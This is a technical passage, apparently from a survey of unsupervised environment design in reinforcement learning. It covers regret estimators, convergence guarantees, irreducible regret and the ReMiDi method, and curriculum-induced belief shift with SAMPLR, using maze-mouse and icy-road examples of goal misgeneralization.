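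These results are indirect evidence about the estimate, because a training method can improve for reasons other than more accurate regret estimates. There is also no obvious reason for the prediction error to pick out the mouse's revealing mazes. Walls and moves work the same way wherever the cheese is, so a network can predict the next state well even when the mouse walks past the cheese.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, study a problem closer to the mouse's. They add a key and a locked door to a standard maze. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only way to the target, so the agent has to fetch the key first. These mazes are rare and much harder than the rest, so the usual regret estimators tend to miss them. Positive value loss gives high scores to levels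 where the agent does better than expected, but the agent usually does worse than expected on hard levels. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one very good run, which is unlikely in the hardest levels.

Their estimator, Maximised Negative Advantage, gives a high estimate when the agent reached a good position and then lost it. At each step, the value function predicts how much return the agent can still get. If the prediction is right and the environment is deterministic, the highest prediction along the path, plus any reward collected before it, is a return the agent could have achieved. The estimate is that return minus the return the agent got.

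Suppose the value function predicts a return of 0.5 at the start, 0.8 once the agent has the key, and 0.3 after it has wandered off, and the run ends with a return of zero. If we ignore discounting and look ahead to the end of the run, the shortfalls from the three states are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, which average about 0.63. Positive value loss would score this run zero, because the agent never did better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo would score it about 0.37 if the agent had once solved the maze with a return of 0.9.

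This estimator could work well for the corner-seeking mouse. Its value function has learned from mazes where the corner held the cheese, so it may predict a high return as the mouse approaches an empty corner. The estimator measures the disappointment that follows. But an overoptimistic value function would also give unsolvable mazes a high score. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. A revealing maze where the mouse has never reached the cheese would therefore score zero, just as with max-latest.

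In Mead and colleagues' experiments, with eight runs per method, the new estimator improved both Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. In mazes with keys, Prioritized Level Replay did extremely poorly with the two older estimators but was the best of the existing methods with the new one. Sampling For Learnability also did poorly there. The researchers suggest that a run's final outcome contains too little information when a small group of levels is much harder than the others. This is a serious limit for learnability, since the levels that matter here are rare and difficult.

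They also combined the estimator with a new level generator to improve the search. PAIRED's generator received a reward only after building a whole maze. The new generator builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, and receives a reward for each part based on what the agent does next. It matched the replay methods in ordinary mazes and beat them in mazes with keys. Its advantage grew when the training mazes went from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, where random search finds fewer mazes that require the key. Training took about four times as long.

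The generator works because the agent sees only a small area around itself. In the goal misgeneralization experiments, the mouse sees the whole grid from the first move, so the generator would have nothing left to build later and would have the same problem as PAIRED.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

PAIRED and Robust Prioritized Level Replay have not been proven to reach a minimax-regret policy, even with a perfect regret estimate. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gave the first convergence proof for this kind of training.

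They simplify the adversary. Instead of a network that builds levels, it is a list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed, finite collection. If *x* stands for the parameters of the agent's network, *y*ᵢ for the probability of level *i*, and *s*ᵢ(*x*) for the agent's regret in that level, the objective is

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{y}\;\sum_i y_i\,s_i(x) + c\,H(y).$$

The last term is a bonus for spreading probability across levels. *H* is entropy, which is largest when all levels are equally likely, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. The bonus keeps the adversary from putting all the probability on one level. It also ensures that, for any given policy, there is a single best set of probabilities and no other local maxima where the adversary could get stuck. The adversary can then stay close to that best response as long as it learns much faster than the agent.

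Monette and colleagues prove that, with suitable learning rates and large enough batches, this procedure finds a nearly stationary policy, meaning that a tiny change in the network's parameters would barely improve the worst-case objective. This is a much weaker property than minimax regret, which requires the lowest worst-case regret of all policies.

The slope of the regret can be small even when the regret is nearly as high as possible. For example, suppose a mouse has one adjustable parameter, and the probability *p* that it goes to the cheese in revealing mazes is the standard logistic function of that parameter. Otherwise it goes to the corner. The adversary presents only revealing mazes, where the mouse's regret is 1 − *p* and the slope of the regret with respect to the parameter has size *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.001, the regret is 0.999 but the slope is only about 0.001. A proof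 that training reaches a slope below 0.01 therefore doesn't rule out this mouse.

The slope in this example equals the learnability score, which helps explain why learnability works well for choosing levels that an agent can learn from. A mouse that almost never reaches the cheese gets almost no training signal to go there, however high its regret. Requiring a smaller slope would exclude this mouse, but the fastest-growing term in the bound on training steps rises with the inverse fourth power of the slope allowed, so lowering that slope from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the term by 10,000.

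The proof is also narrower than Theorem 2 in other ways. It covers only the levels in the fixed collection. A random collection of 4,096 mazes, the size of the buffer in the mouse experiments, would have about a 4% chance of including a distinguishing maze at α = 0.001%. The entropy bonus matters less, because with *c* = 0.01 and 4,096 levels it can add at most about 0.08 to the best policy's worst-case regret. The result also applies to the best policy found at any point in training, which may not be the last one, so the designer has to work out which policy to keep.

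Monette and colleagues analysed one version of their algorithm but used another that performed better. The second version has a more elaborate learning rule, usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones during training, and often scores levels by learnability. The convergence proof requires the adversary to gain exactly what the agent loses, which is true of regret but not of learnability, so they have no convergence guarantee for that version.

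The method's results depended on whether regret could be computed exactly. In a standard maze task where it could, the method with true regret did much better than any other on the worst-case test introduced by Rutherford and colleagues. In XLand-Minigrid, a more varied set of grid tasks where regret had to be estimated with positive value loss, the method clearly improved on earlier ones only when it used learnability.

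## When the worst regret cannot be reduced

The mouse in the maze experiments sees the whole grid, so a single policy can be optimal in every level and reduce the worst-case regret to zero. An agent that sees less may have to act without knowing which level it is in, and some regret, called irreducible regret, can then remain whatever it does. An adversary that looks only for high regret will keep returning to the levels where this occurs, although the agent has nothing left to learn there, and the agent may stop improving on the other levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) calls this regret stagnation. Hidden information can also skew the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, which is a separate problem.

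### Two mazes that look the same

Their example uses two T-shaped mazes, each with a corridor leading to a junction. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the agent can't see which. The correct turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong turn earns −1. The level space also contains ordinary mazes, where the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A single policy could solve all the ordinary mazes.

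An agent that always turns left has no regret in one T-maze and a regret of 2 in the other. An agent that flips a coin earns 0 on average in both mazes, so its regret in each is 1, the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve.

The adversary does best by presenting each T-maze half the time, which gives the agent an expected regret of 1 whatever it does. If the adversary presented the left-turn maze 60% of the time, the agent could always turn left and cut its expected regret to 0.8. If the adversary moved a tenth of its probability to ordinary mazes, where regret is at most 0.9, a coin-flipping agent's expected regret would fall to 0.99 or less. An exact adversary therefore presents only the T-mazes, and the agent gets no practice in ordinary mazes.

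This fully satisfies the minimax-regret objective. An agent that flips a coin at the junction has a worst-case regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or walks into walls in all of them, so the objective ranks both kinds of agent equally. Beukman and colleagues point out that chance and the network's starting point then determine which one training produces. Dennis and colleagues' theorem about solving every solvable level, which Mead and colleagues still cite as the standard guarantee, doesn't help here because no single policy succeeds in both T-mazes.

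Hidden information doesn't always cause irreducible regret. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that, for a finite set of actions, the regret can be zero if and only if some action is optimal in every state that the agent considers possible. If both T-mazes had the goal on the left, the agent wouldn't need to know which one it was in. Stagnation also requires other levels where the agent's regret is lower but could still fall, and which the agent can tell apart from the levels with irreducible regret.

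### How the wrong goal can survive perfect training

The adversary can neglect distinguishing levels. Suppose that, besides the T-mazes, there are ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner and revealing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and that reaching the cheese pays 0.9. A mouse that flips a coin in the T-mazes and otherwise walks to the corner has a regret of 1 in the T-mazes, 0 in the ordinary mazes and 0.9 in the revealing ones. Its worst-case regret of 1 is the smallest possible, so it follows an exact minimax-regret policy. When the mouse could identify every level, any tolerance below 0.91 excluded the corner-seeking mouse, but here even a tolerance of zero does not.

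A smaller irreducible regret does less damage. If the mouse goes to the cheese in a revealing maze with probability *q*, its regret there is 0.9 × (1 − *q*), and the adversary gains nothing by presenting the maze once this falls below the irreducible regret elsewhere. The mouse can therefore stop improving when it goes to the cheese 44% of the time if the irreducible regret is 0.5, but it has to reach 89% if the irreducible regret is 0.1.

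These figures describe what an exact adversary permits at equilibrium. A mouse trained in practice might learn to go to the cheese before the adversary settles on the T-mazes, and keep doing so afterwards. The 2025 maze experiments can't show how often this happens, because their irreducible regret was zero.

### Theorem 3: the guarantee with hidden information

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2, their robustness result for agents that can see the level, to agents that can't. They restrict the agent to policies that act the same way in situations it cannot tell apart. They measure regret in each level against the best of these policies for that level. In the left-turn T-maze, the best such policy is "always turn left", which earns 1.

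The average regret of a policy on a level distribution then has two parts. One is the shortfall from the best average return that any permitted policy could earn on that distribution. The other is the distribution's irreducible regret, which even that best policy incurs. For the coin-flipping agent on an even mix of T-mazes, the shortfall is 0 and the irreducible regret is 1.

Theorem 3 covers any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. Its average return in deployment is at least the best possible there minus ε + *g*, where

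$$g = \min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda)\;-\;\min_{\pi} G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}).$$

The first term is the smallest worst-case regret any permitted policy can achieve. If the game between agent and adversary has an equilibrium, this equals the irreducible regret of the adversary's worst-case distribution. The second term is the irreducible regret of the deployment distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the difference the irreducible regret gap.

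The proof uses the fact that the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution. The policy's regret there is therefore at most the first term plus ε. Subtracting the irreducible part of that regret leaves the shortfall in return. When the agent can see its level, both terms are zero and the result reduces to Theorem 2.

The next table applies this to the T-mazes and ordinary mazes (Theorem 3 does not require returns between 0 and 1). The last column shows the loss for an agent that flips a coin in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze.

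| Levels in deployment | Best possible average return | Irreducible regret | Gap *g* | Loss of the agent that fails ordinary mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both T-mazes, equally often | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half T-mazes (equally often), half ordinary mazes | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary mazes only | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Left-turn T-maze only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the theorem guarantees a return of at least −0.1 − ε. Every policy meets this bound, because the return in an ordinary maze is never negative.

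The last two rows have the same gap for different reasons. In the left-turn T-maze, the agent loses 1 because it hedged against the possibility of a right-turn maze. Every policy with the lowest worst-case regret has this loss, so a better way of choosing among those policies can't remove it. The loss in ordinary mazes is avoidable, because the agent could learn to solve them without doing worse in the T-mazes.

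### Fixing what is settled and training on the rest

Beukman and colleagues propose a fix for the avoidable loss that works on trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done so far in a run.

1. Train the agent and the adversary to an equilibrium, as before. This gives a policy and a set of levels that the adversary uses.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every trajectory that this policy could produce in those levels.
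3. Remove those levels from the adversary's choices. Train again to minimize the worst regret over the remaining levels, changing the agent's behaviour only in trajectories that are not yet fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary has used every level.

Each repetition is called a refined minimax-regret game. In the example, the first round ends with a coin flip at the junction. The second round keeps the coin flip fixed and limits the adversary to the other mazes, where the highest regret is 0.9 and training can reduce it. If these include revealing mazes, a corner-seeking mouse has its highest regret on those, so the adversary has a reason to present them again.

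The final policy is called a *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret* policy, after a related idea in game theory, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. That equilibrium requires a player's strategy to be optimal, under some belief about what is hidden, at every point in a game, including points that play would not normally reach.

Recomputing the minimax-regret choice at every point, using only the levels still possible there, can increase worst-case regret over the whole game. Beukman and colleagues show this with an example in which an agent must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after receiving a clue that is right 99% of the time. Trusting the clue earns $98 on average in either level, a regret of $2. But both levels are still possible after the clue arrives, so an agent that minimizes worst-case regret from that point will ignore the clue and bet at random. Its worst-case regret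 over the whole game is then $100. The repair avoids this by never revising a decision that the agent could face in levels from an earlier round.

### What the refinement theorems promise

Beukman and colleagues prove that, in each refined game, the agent's regret stays the same in all the levels from earlier rounds and its worst regret over the remaining levels does not rise. By induction, the final policy keeps the original minimax-regret guarantee. They also prove that this policy acts like a perfect Bayesian policy on every trajectory it can produce.

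Regret that does not rise may still not fall as far as it could. Each round finds the lowest worst-case regret only among policies that keep the behaviour fixed by earlier rounds, and that behaviour may be unhelpful. Suppose the agent can also wait at the junction, which pays 0 in both T-mazes. Waiting and flipping a coin then have the same worst-case regret of 1. Now add a third maze that looks the same up to the junction, where waiting pays 0.5 and turning either way pays nothing. The first round may settle on the coin flip, since nothing in the T-mazes favours waiting. Later rounds can't change this, so the agent has a regret of 0.5 in the third maze. If it had waited, it would have had no regret there and the same worst case overall.

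Beukman and colleagues mention a stricter rule that would break such ties by comparing the second-worst level, then the third-worst, and so on. Their own method compares only levels that the agent can distinguish from those in earlier rounds.

The repair therefore works against goal misgeneralization only on revealing levels that look different from the hopeless ones by the time the agent has to choose. When they do, the argument behind Theorem 3 applies again to the levels left after the first round. If the agent's worst regret over those levels is at most *W*, and deployment contains only those levels, the agent's loss is at most *W* minus the irreducible regret in deployment. In the example, *W* can fall to zero, which removes the avoidable gap.

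All of this holds only at equilibrium, which training may not reach, and the method needs a new equilibrium in every round.

### ReMiDi

The ReMiDi algorithm (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) keeps one adversary and one policy for each round. To choose a move, it checks whether the agent's trajectory could have occurred in an earlier round. If so, it uses the policy from that round. Otherwise, it uses the newest policy. In theory, the algorithm could take as many rounds as there are levels.

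For their experiments, Beukman and colleagues built a version that needs less computation, based on Robust Prioritized Level Replay, the method that keeps high-regret levels in a buffer. It trains a single network and starts each round with a new buffer, moving on after a fixed amount of training instead of testing for equilibrium. The maze experiments used four buffers, and the other tests with neural networks used two.

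When the program draws a new level, it replays the agent's actions in every level from the earlier buffers and compares the observations. If the observations match throughout the run in any of those levels, the program rejects the new one. Otherwise, it keeps the new level (provided its regret is high enough) and updates the network only on the part of the run after the observations diverge.

### What the experiments found

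Beukman and colleagues first tested the idea, using 50 random seeds, in a game with six levels where the agent makes a single choice between two actions. When each level had its own observation, as for the fully sighted mouse, ordinary minimax-regret training brought regret to zero on every level.

They then paired the levels so that the two in each pair looked the same. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is 1 for the pair with the highest stakes. For each of the other two pairs it is 0.175, calculated from the rewards. Ordinary training soon presented only the high-stakes pair and left regret on the other two above their minimum. ReMiDi reached the minimum on all three.

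Four further experiments used neural networks, exact or nearly exact regret, and ten seeds each:

- *T-mazes.* Half of the randomly drawn levels were T-mazes and the rest were ordinary mazes. The agent saw only a 5-by-5 window in front of it. Robust Prioritized Level Replay trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ten standard test mazes. ReMiDi moved on from the T-mazes after the first buffer and solved more of the test mazes.
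- *Blindfolds.* Half of the levels hid everything from the agent by setting its observations to zero. Robust Prioritized Level Replay again trained almost entirely on these. It still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi.
- *Levers.* The agent pulled one of 64 levers, and only one was correct. When the observation revealed the correct lever, the reward was 1 or −1. When it didn't, the reward was 10 or −10. Both methods found the hidden lever about once in 64 tries, which is the best anyone can do. ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever when it could see which one that was, but Robust Prioritized Level Replay failed at this.
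- *Simulated robots.* In some levels, a robot had to walk forward while the program distorted its movements. In others, it had to guess the sign of one number for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000.

In the lever game, guessing at a hidden lever loses 9.69 on average, a regret of about 19.7. Pulling the wrong lever when the right one is visible has a regret of only 2. An agent that always makes this mistake still has the lowest possible worst-case regret, so an adversary can neglect the cases where the lever is visible.

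The next table gives the robots' average returns after training, without distortion. "Lowest return" is a replay method that picks the levels where the agent scores worst.

| Robot | Robust Prioritized Level Replay | Lowest return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These differences are large compared with the spread between seeds, which was at most 70 for any entry. They show that stagnation happens when the conditions for it are met and that ReMiDi can overcome it, but not how common those conditions are. Beukman and colleagues designed the experiments to have high irreducible regret. In the maze and lever tests, half of all random draws were hopeless levels, and in the lever and robot tests, the guesses had much higher stakes than the useful tasks.

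They note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, because one policy can often do well in every level and current regret estimates are too imprecise to reliably find levels where regret cannot be reduced. The second reason gives only limited reassurance, since an estimate can still stay high on such a level. With max-latest, for example, a single lucky turn in a T-maze sets the best return so far to 1 while the agent's average stays near 0, so the estimate stays near 1 for as long as the agent guesses at random.

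### What the repair costs

To check trajectories, the program must determine whether a given run could have happened in any earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly because their environments were deterministic, but they concede that it may be impractical elsewhere. They suggest training a model to estimate how likely a trajectory is under each earlier adversary. Errors in that model could lead the program to reject a useful level or overwrite behaviour it was meant to preserve.

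Comparison also takes computing, since with buffers of 256 levels, a level drawn for the fourth buffer has to be compared with up to 768 earlier ones. The single network saves memory but is not firmly protected against forgetting. Updating it on new trajectories can change what it does in old ones, so the theorem's guarantee of unchanged regret holds only approximately. Returning to the old buffers from time to time could help, but Beukman and colleagues left this out for simplicity.

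### Later work on stagnation

Monette and colleagues (2025), with Beukman as a co-author, cite regret stagnation as one reason to look beyond regret when scoring levels. The convergence proof for their optimization method does not remove the problem. The method's bonus for spreading probability across levels keeps some ordinary mazes in training, but how many depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus weight of 0.01, the adversary's best response makes a T-maze with a regret of 1 about 22,000 times as likely as an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9. A larger bonus would narrow this difference but also move the objective further from minimax regret. Beukman and colleagues had already argued that a stronger bonus of this kind would help but not solve the underlying problem.

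Learnability, the score *p*(1 − *p*), also has a weakness here. A coin-flipping agent solves each T-maze half the time, which gives the highest possible score of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary maze that it solves 90% of the time. The program would therefore favour the T-mazes even though the agent can't improve in them. Rutherford and colleagues' algorithm limits the damage by filling half of each training batch with new random levels, so the agent still sees ordinary mazes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also chose learnability for its curriculum, because Rutherford and colleagues had found evidence that the usual regret estimates track learnability poorly. Neither study tests the refinement that Beukman and colleagues proposed.

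### Whether it would help with goals

No published experiment appears to have tested ReMiDi on goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement of this kind could address the gap in Theorem 3, but they did not test one. Beukman and colleagues measured how often agents solved levels and how much reward they earned, but did not test a proxy goal against the intended one.

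A test would need an agent with a limited view, some levels with irreducible regret and a small share of revealing levels. ReMiDi would give the adversary a reason to look for the revealing levels again in the second round. But the adversary would still have to find them, and the later buffers draw from the same random mazes as the first.

The check on trajectories could also work against the designer. Suppose the mouse sees only a few squares around itself and walks to the corner without ever passing the cheese. Two mazes with the same walls and starting square then produce the same observations, even if the cheese is hidden in different places. If one of them is in an earlier buffer, the program would reject the other as already covered and leave the walk to the corner unchanged. Random mazes rarely match this closely, but a method such as ACCEL, which makes edited copies of mazes, could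 produce many such pairs.

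## When the curriculum distorts what the agent believes

An agent that can't see where the cheese is has to go by where the cheese usually was in training. If the curriculum presents rare levels more often, the agent can come to act as if they were common. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this mismatch in frequency curriculum-induced covariate shift. Unlike in regret stagnation, where the agent stops learning, here it may learn everything its levels can teach and still do badly because those levels came up with the wrong frequencies.

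One example is a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally covered in black ice, which is hard to spot in advance. A curriculum that looks for difficult roads might give the car many icy ones. The car could then learn to drive slowly even in fair weather, which is a poor way to drive where ice is rare.

### What a history rules out

Write τ for the agent's trajectory so far, or its history. The probability that the agent is in level θ, given that history, follows from Bayes' rule:

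$$P(\theta\mid\tau)=\frac{P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,P(\tau\mid\theta')}.$$

This is the posterior. *P*(θ), the prior, is how often the level comes up. *P*(τ | θ) is how likely the level is to produce this history when the agent takes these actions. The value of continuing with policy π is then an average over the levels that are still possible:

$$V(\pi\mid\tau)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid\tau)\,V(\pi\mid\tau,\theta).$$

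A curriculum changes only *P*(θ) in these formulas. If only one level could have produced the history, *P*(θ) cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the posterior on that level is 1 however often it comes up, as long as it sometimes comes up in both training and deployment. The mouse in the 2025 maze experiments sees the whole grid, so only one level ever fits its history, and the adversary could make levels with moved cheese as common as it liked without misleading the mouse. If several levels fit the history, *P*(θ) doesn't cancel, and the agent learns to act on the curriculum's frequencies.

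To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1% of roads are icy and the curriculum raises this to 50%. Frost lies on the verge beside 90% of icy roads and 5% of clear ones. Driving fast scores 1 on a clear road and −10 on ice, while driving slowly always scores 0.3. Driving fast is therefore better when the probability of ice is below 0.7/11, or about 6.4%.

| What the car has seen | True chance of ice | Chance of ice in the curriculum | Best choice in deployment | Choice the curriculum teaches |
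|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that bears on ice | 1% | 50% | Fast | Slow |
| A verge without frost | 0.1% | 9.5% | Fast | Slow |
| Frost on the verge | 15% | 95% | Slow | Slow |
| The ice itself | 100% | 100% | Slow | Slow |

In the second row, the car has good evidence that the road is clear, and the curriculum still teaches it to crawl. In the third, the car's belief is badly wrong but its choice is right. Jiang and colleagues count a shift as a problem only when it changes which policy is best after some history. They use "aleatoric parameters" for the features of a level that the history leaves unsettled, either because the environment is random or because finding out isn't worthwhile.

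### What hedging costs on an icy road

In a version of this example without frost, the car has no evidence about ice before it chooses its speed. The scores are the same, and 1% of roads are icy. This is still an illustration, but it is simple enough to solve exactly.

A car that always drives fast averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, and a car that always drives slowly averages 0.3. Without seeing the ice, the car can't average more than 0.89.

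The minimax-regret policy instead drives fast about 6% of the time. The best return is 1 on a clear road and 0.3 on an icy one. If the car drives fast with probability *p*, its regret is 0.7 × (1 − *p*) on a clear road and 10.3 × *p* on an icy one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 0.7/11 ≈ 0.06.

| Policy | Return on a clear road | Return on ice | Average with 1% ice | Worst regret |
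|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1 | −10 | 0.89 | 10.3 |
| Always slow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| Fast about 6% of the time (minimax regret) | 0.34 | −0.36 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The minimax-regret car gives up 0.552 of average return, which is exactly the irreducible regret gap that Abdel Sadek and colleagues subtract in their theorem for agents with hidden information. The gap is the smallest worst-case regret, 0.655, minus the irreducible regret in deployment, which is 0.01 × 10.3 = 0.103 because the car that always drives fast has the best average return and has regret only on ice. The loss reaches the theorem's limit here because the minimax-regret car has the same regret on both kinds of road, so its average regret is 0.655 however common ice is.

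At equilibrium, the adversary puts ice on about 6.4% of roads, the share at which fast and slow driving score equally well. That is six times the true frequency, but less extreme than the story about the timid car suggests. Training is unstable at this equilibrium, since slightly more ice teaches the car always to drive slowly and slightly less teaches it always to drive fast.

Whether the 0.55 loss is justified depends on what the designer knows. If ice covered 10% of roads, the car that always drives fast would average −0.10 and the hedging car about 0.27. Regret is measured separately for each level, so it doesn't depend on how often each level occurs in deployment. That suits a designer who doesn't know how common ice is, but it discards useful information if the designer does know.

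The refinement that fixes stagnation doesn't help, because the two roads look identical until the car has chosen its speed, so later rounds of training have nothing to revise. More generally, Beukman and colleagues prove that their refined policy behaves in a Bayesian way, but its prior comes from the minimax-regret adversary rather than from deployment.

### A mouse that looks in the wrong place first

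The same thing can happen to an agent that has learned the right goal. Suppose a mouse sees only the few squares around it and starts at a junction, with the corner ten moves away in one direction and a side room ten moves away in the other. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes and in the side room in the rest, and the mouse has to reach a place to find out whether the cheese is there. A wrong first guess delays the cheese by twenty moves, and each move of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99, as before.

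| Mouse | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the side room | Average with 99% in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the corner first, then the side room | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Checks the side room first, then the corner | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Goes to the corner and stays there | 0.91 | 0 | 0.90 |

If the curriculum puts the cheese in the side room more than half the time, checking the side room first becomes the best policy in training. An exact adversary would stop at half, where the mouse does equally well with either order. A real program can go past half. The unrestricted version of ACCEL moved the cheese in about 99% of its edited copies.

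A mouse trained like this wants the cheese and always gets it. On the original mix of mazes, it still scores lower than the mouse with the wrong goal, 0.75 against 0.90. If the cheese is always in the side room, it scores 0.91 and the mouse with the wrong goal scores 0. In these mazes, the distorted belief leads to a detour, while the wrong goal can lose the whole reward. A false belief can do much more harm on an icy road, where a car can't undo a fast approach to black ice.

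The example also shows why it is hard to judge goals from behaviour. When the mouse could see the whole maze, visiting the corner before fetching the cheese looked like a mild form of pursuing the proxy. When its view is limited and the cheese is usually in the corner, going there first is the best strategy. Until it reaches an empty corner, a mouse that wants the cheese and checks the most likely place first behaves exactly like one that only wants to reach the corner.

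This is only an illustration, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mice saw the whole maze. The standard mazes in this field would suit a real test. In Jiang's *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), for example, the agent sees only a 5-by-5 window in front of it, and its network has a memory, which it needs to remember where it has already looked.

### Leaving the hidden facts alone

The simplest repair is to stop the adversary from choosing the hidden facts. The adversary still picks the shape of the road or the layout of the walls, but the program samples whether there is ice from the true distribution. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. The car then trains with ice on 1% of roads, and the best policy in training is also the best in deployment.

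Naive grounding works well if the hidden fact makes no difference until the last reward, for example when an agent has to guess which of two answers is right, because nothing it could practise beforehand depends on the answer. But a car has to learn to handle skids on ice, and naive grounding gives it that experience only as often as ice naturally occurs. It can therefore perform very well on average and still be dangerous on ice.

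For the mouse with a limited view, naive grounding brings back the original problem of rare revealing levels. The hidden fact, the position of the cheese, is also what reveals the wrong goal. Naive grounding draws this position at its natural frequency, so the adversary can choose only the walls.

### Training on imagined transitions

SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), also by Jiang and colleagues, lets the adversary choose the hidden facts but changes what the agent learns from them. It builds on Robust Prioritized Level Replay, so the agent learns only from levels in the buffer. When the agent plays a level from the buffer, each step works as follows:

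1. The program takes the agent's history so far and works out the posterior over the hidden facts, using their true frequencies as the prior.
2. It draws a set of hidden facts from this posterior.
3. It puts a second simulator into the same physical state as the first, but with the newly drawn facts in place of the real ones.
4. The agent chooses its action from what it has really observed, and the second simulator carries the action out.
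5. The program records the resulting reward and next state. It uses these imagined results, instead of the real ones, to update the policy and to estimate the level's regret.

Meanwhile the run continues in the real level, so the adversary's choice still determines which histories the agent reaches.

In the driving experiment, each stretch of track, called a tile, is icy with probability *q*, which is drawn for each track from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of 1/16, or about 6%. After a car has crossed some tiles, the posterior for *q* is another Beta distribution, with the number of icy tiles added to the first parameter and the number of clear tiles added to the second. Suppose the car has crossed 20 tiles, 5 of them icy. The posterior is Beta(6, 30), so the imagined tiles ahead are icy about 17% of the time. If all 20 had been clear, the posterior would be Beta(1, 35), and the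 imagined tiles would be icy just under 3% of the time. In either case, the real track ahead might be solid ice, but the car trains on what someone who knew the true distribution of *q* and had crossed those 20 tiles would expect.

Written as an objective, SAMPLR maximizes

$$\overline{U}_{\mathcal D}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[\,\overline{U}(\pi\mid\tau)\,\bigr],$$

where 𝒟 is the distribution of histories that the curriculum produces, and the bar on *U* means that the expected return after each history uses the true posterior. The curriculum decides which situations the agent practises, and the true frequencies decide what happens next.

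### What the optimality result covers

Jiang and colleagues first show that a policy that exactly maximizes this objective is optimal under the true frequencies after every history that training can produce. This is because the agent can act differently after each history, so the best policy overall is also the best one after each history, however much weight the curriculum gives it.

The weights matter once training is only approximate, as they did for the corner-seeking mouse. A car trained on naturally occurring roads to within ε of the best average score can still drive very badly in the rare situations that follow a skid. SAMPLR has a stronger guarantee. If the agent is within ε of the best achievable score on the levels where its regret is highest, it is within ε on every level that has some chance of occurring, however small. The proof measures how far the agent falls short of the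 best policy under the true frequencies. The adversary picks the levels where this shortfall is largest, so if it is at most ε there, it is at most ε on every such level.

That first step only works if the adversary maximizes this particular shortfall, which uses the true posterior and differs from ordinary regret. On the road without frost, SAMPLR's ideal car always drives fast. Under the theorem, this is optimal even on the icy road, because a car given only the true frequencies would have done the same, but its ordinary regret there is 10.3. Jiang and colleagues write that SAMPLR keeps the worst-case regret guarantee of the replay method underneath it, which is true only if regret is redefined as this shortfall. SAMPLR protects against handling a rare situation badly when there was evidence of it, but unlike the minimax-regret car, it has no protection against bad luck that nobody could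 have foreseen.

SAMPLR requires a simulator that can be reset to any chosen state and a designer who knows the true frequencies of the hidden facts. Simulators usually allow this kind of reset, or a programmer can adapt them. When they can't, Jiang and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment, which they leave to future work. They note that the frequencies can come from the rules, as in games of chance, or from estimates based on data, including data collected during training. They warn that biased estimates will bias the policy.

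### Fruit and black ice

The first experiment tests whether the shift does any harm. An agent has to get through up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one of them gives a reward, and the agent isn't told which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana gives 10 when it is correct. Always eating the apple yields 2.1 on average and always eating the banana yields 3.0, so the banana is the better choice unless the apple is correct more than 10/13 of the time, or about 77%. A curriculum therefore has to raise the apple's share by only seven percentage points to make the apple the better choice in training.

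Jiang and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps, with ten runs per method. Domain randomization used the right frequencies, but its agents had trouble with the doors and their average return levelled off at about 1.0. Robust Prioritized Level Replay did worst. Its curriculum swung the apple's share up and down, so the better fruit kept changing and the agent never settled on one. With naive grounding, the same method kept the share at 70%, still increased the number of rooms, and produced agents that ate the banana whenever they reached the end. When the researchers changed the apple's true share to 50% and 30%, further from the tipping point, ordinary replay suffered less.

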